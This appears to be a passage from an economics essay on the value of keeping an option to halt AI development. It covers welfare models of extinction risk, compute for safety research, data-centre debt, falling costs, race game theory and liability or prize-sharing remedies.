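Patience can make a planner more or less cautious, depending on the kind of extinction risk she faces. If extinction would come immediately or not at all, a more patient planner accepts more risk because she values future growth more. With γ at 1, she accepts a 69% risk at a discount rate of 1% but only 34% at 5%. If extinction is certain but comes later, patience makes her more cautious. With γ at 1.5, she accepts it only if it is at least 613 years away at a discount rate of 1%, or 118 years away at 5%.

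Growiec and Prettner also ask what society should pay for safety if halting AI development is impossible. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever, even with γ at 1. Because the economy grows by 30% a year, people would be poorer than today for only about seven years and richer after that. Even to remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk fifty years later, the planner would give up about a quarter of consumption.

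Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gets a large but less extreme figure from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

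These sums measure the value of making AI safe while keeping its benefits. A halt removes the danger but also gives up benefits, so it is worth less than an equally effective cure. The estimates still suggest that the carrying cost of a halt option, *c*, is small compared with what is at stake, because inspectors and monitoring would cost far less than a quarter of consumption.

### Moving computing power into safety research

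*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one way society can reduce the danger without halting. In the model, an AI company initially devotes 50% of its computing power to research that makes AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. In 18 months, AI goes from automating the work of programmers to outperforming the top human experts.

In Gan's model, the danger from AI grows with the time spent at each level of capability and with each step to a higher level, however quickly that step comes. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both dangers. Slower development gives this knowledge more time to accumulate before each step, but exposes society to each level for longer.

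Suppose customers give up about two months' worth of the services they would normally receive over the period, and the company spends the freed computing power on safety research, most heavily at the beginning. Development is not delayed. A 75% probability of catastrophe falls to 51%, and a 25% probability falls to 14%. In both cases the accumulated danger drops by about half.

Halving capability research to free computing power for safety research postpones the end of the period by only about four months, because the company's stock of computing power doubles every six months. The better source of computing power for the extra safety research depends on how much customers can use of what capability research no longer needs at the end. If they can use all of it at once, they lose a lot from delay, so the extra safety research should draw on customer services. If they can use none of it, capability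 research should contribute too. Gan's answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of computing power. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power was for uses other than serving paying customers, which would make capability research the better source there.

The starting probability of 75% is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability to 40%. The model can therefore compare ways of reducing the danger, but it isn't evidence that a pause would reduce it that much.

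Safety research can make a halt option more or less valuable. In the worked example, a perfect halt was worth the smaller of the harm it prevents and the benefits it makes possible. If safety research cuts the probability of danger from 75% to 51%, that value rises from 25 to 49, because the planner is more likely to get the benefits the option lets her pursue. A cut from 25% to 14% lowers the value slightly, from 75 to 70. A company that has paid for safety research therefore still has good reason to want a working halt.

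### Stopping on schedule and stopping on news

Most of these models estimate the value of halting, delaying or making AI safer, but not the value of having the option to halt, because the planner never learns anything that would change her decision. Jones's planner knows the yearly risk from the start, so eighty years without a catastrophe would teach her nothing. Houlden, Binder, and Growiec and Prettner also fix the risks in advance, so quasi-option value is zero in all of these models.

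The ability to stop can still be valuable when no new information arrives. An AI that Jones's planner could never switch off would eventually cause extinction, so she would refuse it, and utility would stay at 6. With γ at 2, 30% growth and a 1% risk, a planned stop after five years raises expected utility to about 6.4. This 7% gain resembles Traeger's simple option value because it comes from being free to act later without learning anything.

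Gan does include some uncertainty, since a company may have to commit to how it divides its computing power before it knows how well safety research works. In the cases Gan tests, the company loses little by committing early unless safety research also makes AI more capable. But this measures the value of knowing how well safety research works, whereas the value of a halt option depends on learning whether AI is dangerous.

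Bostrom's model with safety tests comes closest to measuring the value of being able to halt. The planner does not know the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. As safety research progresses, she runs tests, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. She launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. Testing always leaves her better off than the best fixed pause, but only slightly, because the tests are infrequent and imprecise.

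The average risk is 50% at the start. If we ignore any safety progress between tests, passing one test lowers it to about 20% and failing one raises it to about 80%. Neither result would make Bostrom's planner give up superintelligence for good, because both are below the 97% threshold for doing so. Reaching that threshold would take more than a dozen failures in a row. On his assumptions, the right to halt permanently is therefore worth almost nothing, although the right to delay a launch is valuable.

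The other welfare assumptions yield a price once we add the perfect warning and the perfect halt from the worked example. The highest risk a planner would accept reveals how she weighs the loss against the gain. If she is indifferent at 16%, for instance, the loss must be about 5.3 times the gain. With a gain of 100 and a 10% probability of danger, the results are:

| Welfare assumptions | Highest risk accepted | Loss in a catastrophe | Value of a perfect halt |
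|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, average lifespan of people now alive | 97% | 3 | 0.3 |
| Consumption, γ = 1, a year of life worth 6 | 59% | 70 | 7 |
| Consumption, γ = 1.5, a year of life worth 6 | 16% | 530 | 53 |
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5 | 0.28% | 36,000 | 90 |

The same warning and halt are worth 300 times as much in the last row as in the first. However large the loss becomes, their value cannot exceed 90, the expected benefit that the halt makes possible.

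## Sunk compute, debt and falling costs

In most of the growth models, the planner can switch AI off at no cost. But companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, some of it borrowed, and a halt could leave them with idle buildings and unpaid loans. That makes a halt more expensive and gives more people a reason to oppose it. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, so a halt begun in a few years may not hold for as long as one begun today.

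### Money spent and services lost

A *sunk cost* is money that nobody can get back. A planner deciding whether to halt should ignore it but count the services that idle chips would have provided.

The amount already spent on a data centre doesn't affect how much society would lose if a halt closed it. Suppose a company has spent $8 billion on one that will last four years. Its services are worth $3 billion a year, and power and staff cost $0.5 billion a year, so closing it would lose a net $10 billion (ignoring interest). If the halt let it go on serving customers with existing models, and those services were worth $2 billion a year, the loss would be only $4 billion. If the data centre was a bad investment, with services worth just $1 billion a year, closing it would still lose $2 billion.

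Construction does raise the cost of a later halt, though. Before the company builds, a halt gives up $10 billion of services but saves $8 billion in construction costs, for a net loss of $2 billion. Once the data centre is finished, a halt loses the whole $10 billion. A planner who would have halted before construction can therefore have good reason to continue after it, without committing the sunk cost fallacy.

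In the formula for the price of a halt, these lost services are part of *B*, the benefit that society gives up when it halts on a false alarm. Raising *B* from 100 to 120 would lower the price of the imperfect halt from 9 to 8.1 if nothing else changed.

### The size of the buildout

Five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together put more than $400 billion into capital spending in 2025, over four times the roughly $97 billion they spent in 2020, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which for the first time is more than these companies' operations bring in.

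The *hyperscalers*, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, issued an average of about $28 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, and about $120 billion in 2025, according to Chicago Booth (2026). The Bank of England expects their AI-related bonds to exceed $305 billion in 2026, around 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank also counts leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit, which bring the companies' potential exposure to slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

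Much of this money buys equipment that doesn't last. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment. If that equipment stays useful for five years, it depreciates by about $1.1 billion a year. If two-thirds of the $800 billion for 2026 also goes to such equipment, what is bought in that one year will depreciate by more than $100 billion a year.

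Two idle years would use up 40% of a chip's useful life on this assumption. The loss would be smaller if the halt also slowed the arrival of better chips, because old chips become obsolete largely through competition from newer ones.

### What stopping would cost

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses a Federal Reserve model to estimate how the AI boom has affected the American economy. Spending on data centres and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, but it has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because most of the extra spending goes on imports. Together with the accompanying rise in share prices, it has raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

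If the boom ended and the AI-related gains in share prices disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. In the model, this does not come close to causing a recession. By the end of the second year, output would be roughly $250 billion a year lower than it would otherwise have been. At the $10 million per life that Jones takes from US policymakers, sparing every American a 1-in-14,000 risk of death would be worth the same amount.

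The effect is small partly because the economy is already close to full employment. Extra demand from data centres pushes up interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment that depends on borrowing. Some of that investment would recover if the boom ended.

These figures may well be too low for a halt. Furman presents them as one model's result, and they describe investors changing their minds, not a government ordering every developer to stop on the same day. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is becoming more likely to spread to others. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that the five largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending.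 A halt would remove much of that expected growth.

On the other hand, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and productivity have been small so far. A halt will probably become more disruptive as more firms come to depend heavily on AI.

Bankruptcy proceedings, half-finished construction, months of unemployment and a credit squeeze on healthy firms all add to *K*, the cost of halting. In the worked example, society incurs *K* in 7.5% of cases, so each extra unit of *K* lowers the option's value by 0.075. Raising *K* from 20 to 100 cuts the value from 9 to 3. At 140 the value is zero, because a planner who receives a warning would do equally well by ignoring it.

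A wave of investment that raised *K* from 20 to 100 would therefore destroy 6 units of option value, a loss that doesn't appear in any company's accounts. Arrow and Fisher's notional tax on development would apply here too, so a planner should approve the investment only if its other net benefits exceed 6 units.

### Counting each loss once

It is easy to count the same loss several times. Suppose again that a halt closes a data centre whose future services were worth $10 billion. The owner marks down the asset by $10 billion, the owner's shares lose $10 billion, and a bank reports a loss because the owner defaults on its loan. Adding these up gives more than $20 billion. But the data centre was worth $10 billion only because of the services it was going to provide, and the shares were worth more only because the company owned it. The default moves part of the loss from the shareholders to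 the bank. Since *B* already includes the lost services, none of these sums belongs in *K*.

*K* should count lost output only as what goes unproduced while data-centre builders and engineers look for other work. GDP counts spending on a new data centre as output, but to a planner that spending is part of the cost of getting AI services. If the builders and engineers find other work, society gets houses or power stations instead. Furman's figures come closer to measuring this loss than total spending on data centres does, because they allow for the housing and other investment that picks up when interest rates fall. They also leave out productivity gains from AI, so they overlap little with *B*.

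### Who would lose from a halt

A halt can cost the owners of AI companies much more than it costs society, because other people gain some of what the owners lose. If a company has to sell its chips cheaply, the buyer gets a bargain. If customers go back to ordinary software, the makers of that software gain. Suppose the owners lose 150 and other people gain 130 of it. Society's cost is then 20, far below 140, so a planner should halt after a warning, but owners who used their own loss of 150 in the same calculation would continue.

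Debt can make owners even more eager to continue. Consider a company that owes its lenders 80. If it continues, it has a 60% chance of being worth 200 and a 40% chance of being worth nothing. If it halts, it can sell its assets for 60, all of which goes to the lenders. The owners can expect 0.6 × (200 − 80) = 72 if the company continues and nothing if it halts. They would continue even if the chance of success were only 5%, since the lenders bear the losses from failure.

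The lenders in this example want the company to halt, because they would get 60 for certain instead of 48 on average. But if the halt made the assets so hard to sell that the chips fetched only 20, the lenders would also do better if the company continued.

A data centre that can still serve customers is much better collateral than an empty one, which is a practical reason to design a halt that keeps chips in use. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to forbid large training runs while letting people keep using current AI. They admit that their agreement would still impose costs on industry and financial markets.

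Contracts can also change who bears the loss. Van Nieuwerburgh gives the example of Hyperion, a giant data centre for Meta. A joint venture owns it and has borrowed $27 billion, and Meta will lease it for four years at a time. Meta can leave at each renewal, but if the data centre then sells for less than an agreed value, Meta has to make up the difference. Meta therefore has an option to abandon the project, and the guarantee gives the lenders some protection if it does. In a halt, however, many such guarantees could fall due when the companies behind them were least able to pay.

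More and more people have a financial stake in the AI buildout. Chicago Booth lists private-credit funds, insurers and pension funds among those that lend to the developers of leased data centres. By Furman's count, seven companies in the buildout account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared, so anyone who saves through the stock market probably owns shares in them. Suppliers benefit too. Carollo and colleagues note that prices have risen for memory chips and other data-centre inputs.

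Governments would have to deal with the consequences, and the Bank of England points out that rising public debt has left them less able to respond to shocks. A finance minister who can't afford to rescue banks and pension funds has a strong reason to oppose a halt, whatever she thinks about AI.

This opposition mostly affects halt reliability, *q*. If it halved *q* from 0.5 to 0.25, the price would fall from 9 to 4.5, the same drop as raising *K* from 20 to 80 would cause. Policies unrelated to AI safety can therefore protect the halt option. For instance, the AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* calls for rules to keep pension funds out of speculative securities linked to data centres. The rules are meant to protect savers, but they would also leave fewer pensions dependent on continued AI development.

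Governments could also promise to compensate the owners. Compensation is a transfer, so it adds to *K* only through the harm the extra taxes do. But a company that expects to get its money back in a halt has less reason to be careful about what it builds, which would increase the compensation owed.

### How long a halt would hold

A halt would leave existing chips intact, so if it collapsed, or a country secretly broke it, companies could restart their data centres much sooner than they could build new ones. If factories kept producing chips during a two-year halt, and computing power kept doubling every six months as it does for the company in Gan's model, it would grow 16-fold. If better algorithms also tripled what each chip could do every year, the effective increase would be 144-fold, and developers could use all of it as soon as the halt ended. Carlsmith worries that an *overhang* like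 this could harm a civilisation that hasn't adapted to the progress it has stored up. Limiting chip production as well would shrink the overhang but raise *K*.

Falling costs also let smaller groups do what once took a large company. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

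The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows what this could mean for a halt. It would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a one-gigawatt campus contains about $28 billion of computing equipment, or 56,000 times as much. If the cost of a given result falls by a factor of *g* each year, a cluster that costs *R* times less than the campus can match what the campus does today after

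**ln *R* / ln *g*** years.

A bigger hidden cluster would catch up much sooner. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers took $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The last column of this table covers the case where someone gathers that many chips in one place.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years for 16 H100s to match today's campus | Years for $3 billion of hidden chips |
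|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 15.8 | 3.2 |
| 3-fold | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 5-fold | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| 13-fold | 4.3 | 0.9 |

Finding the large caches matters far more than policing the small ones, because if costs fall by a factor of three each year, the large cluster needs two years and the small one needs a decade.

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models, not training them, and part of the fall in cost came from new, more efficient models that a halt might stop companies from building. The fall also slows, from a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance first appears to 4.7-fold a year two years later. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a range of 5-fold to 10-fold a year for leading models, and they stress that much of the progress on benchmarks came from using more expensive models. This is somewhat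 reassuring, because a small cluster would have to catch up with today's best models before it could go beyond them.

However, training also gets cheaper, because better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power, as Epoch AI notes in its work on measuring capabilities. Any fixed limit on training therefore weakens over time. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and leave those below 10²² unmonitored. If training became three times as efficient every year, the ban would have to drop to 10²² in a little over four years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. By then, runs small enough to go unmonitored under the draft would be as dangerous as the ones it bans. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, which could slow this process, but such research is hard to monitor.

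Open-weight models make the problem worse because nobody can recall their weights once they are published, and each drop in the cost of computing lets more people run or modify the models. The Bank of England names open-weight models and AI agents as areas where capabilities have grown since July.

A halt that holds for only a few years can still be worth ordering if researchers use the time to make AI safer. If they failed to do so in half of all successful halts, the expected harm that warnings let society avert would drop from 30 to 15, and the value of the option would drop from 9 to 1.5. That value would be somewhat higher if we counted the benefits that society recovers when development resumes.

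### Large targets and a narrow supply chain

The same investment boom also makes a halt easier to enforce. A 200-megawatt campus is very hard to hide because it uses about as much electricity as 170,000 American households and needs its own substations and high-voltage connections. Tens of thousands of small clusters in ordinary offices would be much harder to inspect, even if they had the same total computing power.

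The supply chain for these chips is also concentrated in very few places, and Carlsmith regards it as a significant source of leverage for restraining AI development. According to Scher and colleagues, monitoring is practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and authorities can track new ones from a small number of manufacturers. The smuggling through Malaysia shows that some chips will escape tracking, but $3 billion of chips would fill only about a tenth of a one-gigawatt campus.

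Higher reliability can make up for a higher cost of halting. Suppose that concentrating AI in a few huge data centres raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.75, while the debt behind those data centres raised *K* from 20 to 60. The price would still be

0.75 × [30 − 9 − 60 × 0.15] = 9.

The higher reliability may not last as long as the debt. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait to make an agreement, the more likely chips are to spread and supply-chain bottlenecks are to loosen. If *q* then fell back to 0.5 while *K* stayed at 60, the option would be worth 6.

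## How rivals erode the option

So far, the planner has had no rivals. Companies and governments do have rivals, and while one waits for better evidence, another may take the irreversible step. Economists use the term *preemption* for acting early because a rival would otherwise act first, and it can eliminate the whole value of waiting.

### Undercutting and holding back

In the continuous-time model's example, the project costs 100, is worth 100 today, and has a volatility of 30%. A firm without rivals should wait until the project is worth 250, and the firm's right to start it is worth 32.6.

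Suppose two firms hold this right and only the first to start gets anything. If one plans to start at 250, the other can start at 249 and make a profit of 149. The first firm would do better to start at 248, and so on down. The undercutting ends at 100, where starting earns nothing. One of the firms therefore starts today, and the right, which was worth 32.6 to a single holder, is worth zero to both.

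Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole worked out this logic for new technologies in 1985. In 2002 Steven Grenadier combined it with option theory and found that the value of waiting shrinks quickly as more firms compete. Few real races are as harsh as the example. If the runner-up also gains something, the undercutting ends sooner and waiting keeps some of its value.

Uncertainty can restore rivals' incentive to wait. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) models two firms whose research may fail, so the first to start can still lose. A firm then gains little by starting early and may provoke its rival into an expensive race. If the value of the prize is volatile enough and the research risky enough, both firms hold back. Huisman and Kort (2003) examine the same conflict between securing a monopoly and avoiding the cost of a failed technology.

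Which of these applies to AI depends largely on how much the winner takes. It also matters that the AI companies are already racing, because fear of starting a race no longer gives them a reason to hold back.

### When the loser shares the catastrophe

In most of these models, a firm that fails loses only what it spent. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a failure that harms everyone, including the rival that held back. Two players, either companies or countries, compete to deploy *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower.

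Deployment costs the leader *I*. With probability π the system is safe and creates a prize *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S* and the leader keeps the rest. If the system is unsafe, each player loses *D*. On average, the two players get:

**leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I***

**follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D***

The expected loss (1 − π)*D* is the same in both lines. A player who lets the rival go first saves the cost of deployment but still suffers any catastrophe, so the size of *D* does not affect the choice between leading and following. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

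Suppose that *I* is 10, π is 0.8, *D* is 100 and the follower gets no share of the prize. The model then has three thresholds:

| Threshold | Meaning | Formula | Value of *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Leading beats following | *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π] | 12.5 |
| Private break-even | The leader expects a profit | [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)π] | 37.5 |
| Planner's | The two players together expect a profit | [*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*] / π | 62.5 |

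If the prize is worth 20, the leader can expect 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and the follower −20, so each player would rather lead. Tan calls prize values between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region", because players there rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

The width of this region is the private break-even minus the preemption threshold, or 25 in the example. When the follower gets nothing, the width equals (1 − π)*D*/π, so doubling *D* to 200 doubles the width to 50. Tan's Proposition 3 subtracts the thresholds in the opposite order, which reverses the sign and would make the difference fall as *D* grows, but the conclusion that the region widens is still correct.

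The planner's threshold is higher than the private break-even because she counts the catastrophe twice, once for each player. If ten countries each stood to lose 100, she would count all ten losses and her threshold would be 262.5, while the preemption threshold would still be 12.5.

*D* stops cancelling if the players think they differ in how careful they are. Suppose a company believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. It expects that leading would lower the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth 10 to it. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would rather lead than follow for any prize above zero. This motive grows with *D*, so the people most worried about catastrophe have the most reason to hurry. Two companies can each believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right.

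### If nobody deploys

Tan's preemption threshold compares leading with following but leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys, in which case each gets zero. Including it changes the result a lot. The next table uses the same numbers and assumes that if both players rush, each is equally likely to deploy first.

| Prize *V* | Deploy while the rival holds back | Hold back while the rival deploys | Both rush | Both hold back |
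|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −22 | −20 | −21 | 0 |
| 20 | −14 | −20 | −17 | 0 |
| 30 | −6 | −20 | −13 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | −20 | −5 | 0 |
| 70 | 26 | −20 | 3 | 0 |

With a prize of 20 or 30, a player does best to rush if the rival rushes and to hold back if the rival holds back. Mutual restraint is stable because a player who breaks it ends up with a negative payoff. This holds throughout Tan's suicide region, where players may end up racing but can avoid it if they trust each other.

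With a prize of 50, each player does better by deploying, whatever the rival does, even though both would do better if both held back. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which people often use to explain why nobody can stop building AI. Here it arises only for prizes between 37.5 and 62.5. Above 62.5, a race leaves the two players better off on average than never deploying.

Tan reports that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that restraint becomes stable once the expected loss from the shared risk exceeds the advantage of moving first. The same is true in the table. With a prize of 50, moving first is worth 40 − 10 = 30 and the expected loss is 20. If *D* rose from 100 to anything above 150, the expected loss would exceed 30, and a player who trusted the rival to hold back would hold back too. *Equilibrium Strategies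 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a game between states could create conditions for cooperation.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, when players can still choose whether to cooperate, and that once the race is under way, each should expect the other to speed up. If a player is sure that the rival will deploy, the "both hold back" column is irrelevant and the suicide region is as bad as its name suggests. But that certainty is an assumption about the rival, and it does not follow from the cancellation of *D*.

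Tan also contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike survives, so Tan gives it a payoff of zero and finds that a larger *D* does deter a first strike. With the example's numbers, the threshold for striking would be 37.5, the same as the private break-even. AI differs only as long as the rival is going to deploy anyway.

Other writers have questioned whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma on similar grounds. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence is as powerful as supporters of a race believe, then racing risks war, loss of control and the undermining of democracy. They conclude that the great powers face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would cooperate if it trusted the other to do the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a country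 that races because it expects its rival to race helps make that expectation come true.

With a prize of 20, holding back is the better choice if a player thinks there is at least an 18% chance that the rival will hold back too. With a prize of 30, the chance has to be at least 54%. In this range, an agreement could work just by making each side more confident that the other will hold back, although Tan doubts that voluntary pause agreements can work without a change in the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, more confidence would not help, because each side would break the agreement even if it fully trusted the other.

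### Thresholds without an option price

Tan presents the work as an extension of real option theory, and the value of the prize follows geometric Brownian motion, like *X* in the earlier examples. But volatility does not appear in any of the three thresholds. Each one compares payoffs at a single moment, so almost any other random process would give the same thresholds. Tan acknowledges this and leaves it to future research to price the option to wait.

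Because of this omission, 62.5 understates how large a prize would justify deploying today. At that prize the planner only breaks even, and someone with an option to wait usually wants more than that. In Tan's model the probability of safety rises with research time, quickly at first and then more slowly. If four years of research have brought it to 80%, a fifth would bring it to 86.6%. Deploying then would be worth about 17 instead of zero (ignoring interest and assuming the prize has not changed), so the planner should wait.

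The model gives a reason rivals might deploy too early, but it doesn't estimate how much of the halt option's value a race destroys.

### Warnings in the middle of a race

Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would shock governments and companies into cooperating, as many people expect. It would make the players raise their estimate of *D*, but *D* cancels out, so they would go on racing unless the disaster led regulators to change the payoffs. If each player thought itself safer than the other, the warning would even speed them up.

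That conclusion is too strong, because a larger *D* makes leading less attractive relative to mutual restraint, even though it doesn't affect the comparison between leading and following. With a prize of 30, doubling *D* from 100 to 200 lowers how confident each player must be that the other will hold back, from 54% to 21%. With a prize of 50, the same change turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each player must be at least 60% confident that the other will hold back.

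A warning would probably also lower people's estimates of π, the probability that a system is safe, and π does not cancel. If the estimate fell from 80% to 70% and *D* stayed at 100, a player facing a prize of 50 would expect to lose 5 by deploying alone, so restraint would again be stable.

But each player has to take the warning seriously and know that the other does too. If a company discovers a danger in its laboratory and keeps it secret, it has no reason to expect its rivals to slow down. An incident that everyone can see and investigate is much more useful.

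The break-ins of 2026 are only a weak test of Tan's model. Within about two months, the leaders of four rival companies had endorsed a slower pace, which is more than the model would predict. But they gave up very little by endorsing it, and the model describes what players do when the prize is within reach.

### Making the winner pay or share

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is a *private liability*, a sum that only the player who deploys an unsafe system has to pay. Because the follower doesn't pay it, it doesn't cancel. A liability of 2*D*, or 200 in the example, raises the preemption threshold to

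(10 + 0.2 × 200) / 0.8 = 62.5,

which is the planner's threshold. The leader then faces the other player's loss as well as its own.

Nobody could collect this money after human extinction, so Tan proposes that companies deposit it beforehand, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, even if the system caused no harm. This design needs far less money than the formula suggests, because under the formula the leader pays only in the 20% of cases in which the system turns out to be unsafe. If a company were certain to lose its deposit for skipping certification, a deposit of 40, a fifth as much, would deter it equally.

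No one could afford even a fifth as much if *D* is the cost of civilisation ending, and Tan accepts that no company or government could post twice the cost of global ruin. Liability is better suited to disasters that society would survive, where *D* is large but finite. A smaller deposit would still help, because every increase in the deposit raises the threshold for preemption.

The other remedy is to give the follower a share of the prize. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2020, the *windfall clause*, under which AI developers would redistribute extremely large profits. The share that brings the preemption threshold up to the planner's is

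***S*\* = (1 − π)*D* / [*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*].**

In the example, this share is 20/50, or 0.4, which makes the private break-even 62.5 as well. The players' combined payoff is zero at the planner's threshold, and a share of 0.4 gives each of them exactly zero, so neither has a reason to rush.

As *D* grows, *S*\* rises towards one half but never reaches it. At a *D* of 1,000, it is 0.49. A government that has no idea how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore aim for a nearly equal split with little error. At exactly one half, the preemption threshold is infinite, because both players get the same share and each would rather the other gave up the 10 it takes to deploy.

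Each remedy can also reduce how much of the other is needed. If the follower gets a fifth of the prize, the liability needed falls from 200 to 100.

Liability and prize-sharing both depend on someone being able to enforce them. If only one company has to post a deposit, it will wait until the prize reaches 62.5, while its rival will still rush in at 12.5. No regulator has authority over developers in both the United States and China, so a liability covering both countries would need an international agreement. Tan also assumes that the winner will dominate the loser militarily, economically and politically, and a winner that powerful could refuse to share the prize. A promise to share therefore becomes less reliable as the victory becomes more decisive, even though the loser needs it more.

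### The price of halting alone

In the worked example, a successful halt stops all development. A halt by a single company or country is worth less, because its rivals may cause the same catastrophe.

Warnings in that example let society avert an expected harm of 30. Suppose that rivals would cause the same catastrophe anyway in 60% of the cases where the halt would have prevented it. The harm averted is then only 12. If the losses from false alarms and the cost of halting stay the same, the price is

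0.5 × [12 − 9 − 3] = 0.

The halt has lost its entire value, even before carrying costs.

| Share of prevented catastrophes that rivals cause anyway | Imperfect halt | Perfect halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 50 |
| 20% | 6 | 40 |
| 40% | 3 | 30 |
| 60% | 0 | 20 |

A perfect halt keeps some value as long as there is any chance that the rivals won't cause the catastrophe, but an imperfect one loses its value before that chance reaches zero, because false alarms and the losses from halting outweigh the remaining benefit.

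The assumption that the other terms stay the same is debatable, because rivals that continue may still give society some of the benefits of AI when the alarm was false. If rivals supplied 60% of the benefits as well as 60% of the catastrophes, the imperfect halt would be worth 2.7 to society. The company that halted would still lose its customers, so it might value the halt at much less.

Halting alone can also make things worse. Anthropic warned in June that unilateral slowdowns could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). In the worked example, if rivals cause 40% of the catastrophes that the halt would have prevented, the halt is worth 3. Of the thousand societies in that example, 45 halt successfully after a false alarm. If halting also gave careless rivals the lead, and they caused a catastrophe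 in six of those 45 otherwise safe societies, the halt's remaining value would be gone.

The time rivals need to catch up limits how long a lone halt is useful. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead that wants to stay in front could halt for three months at most. If all the American companies halted together, they might have up to a year. That would be long enough for the shorter of the late pauses Bostrom recommends, but not for removing a danger that takes many years of research to remove.

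### Stopping alone or on a condition

Debates about a pause often make little progress because one side proposes that everyone stop and the other objects to stopping alone. The blogger Scott Alexander parodies this in his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. The opponent keeps asking what happens when China races ahead, however often the supporter explains that China would pause too. Alexander would prefer to discuss the real difficulties of a mutual pause, such as the chance that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat.

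In the autumn of 2026 Alexander criticised people who want companies to stop developing advanced AI even if others continue. He called their position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and took it to include the view that worried employees should quit and that worried countries should restrict AI whatever others do. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Alexander argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on a fallback he calls Plan C. He argues that this fallback will be lost if the most careful companies quit now.

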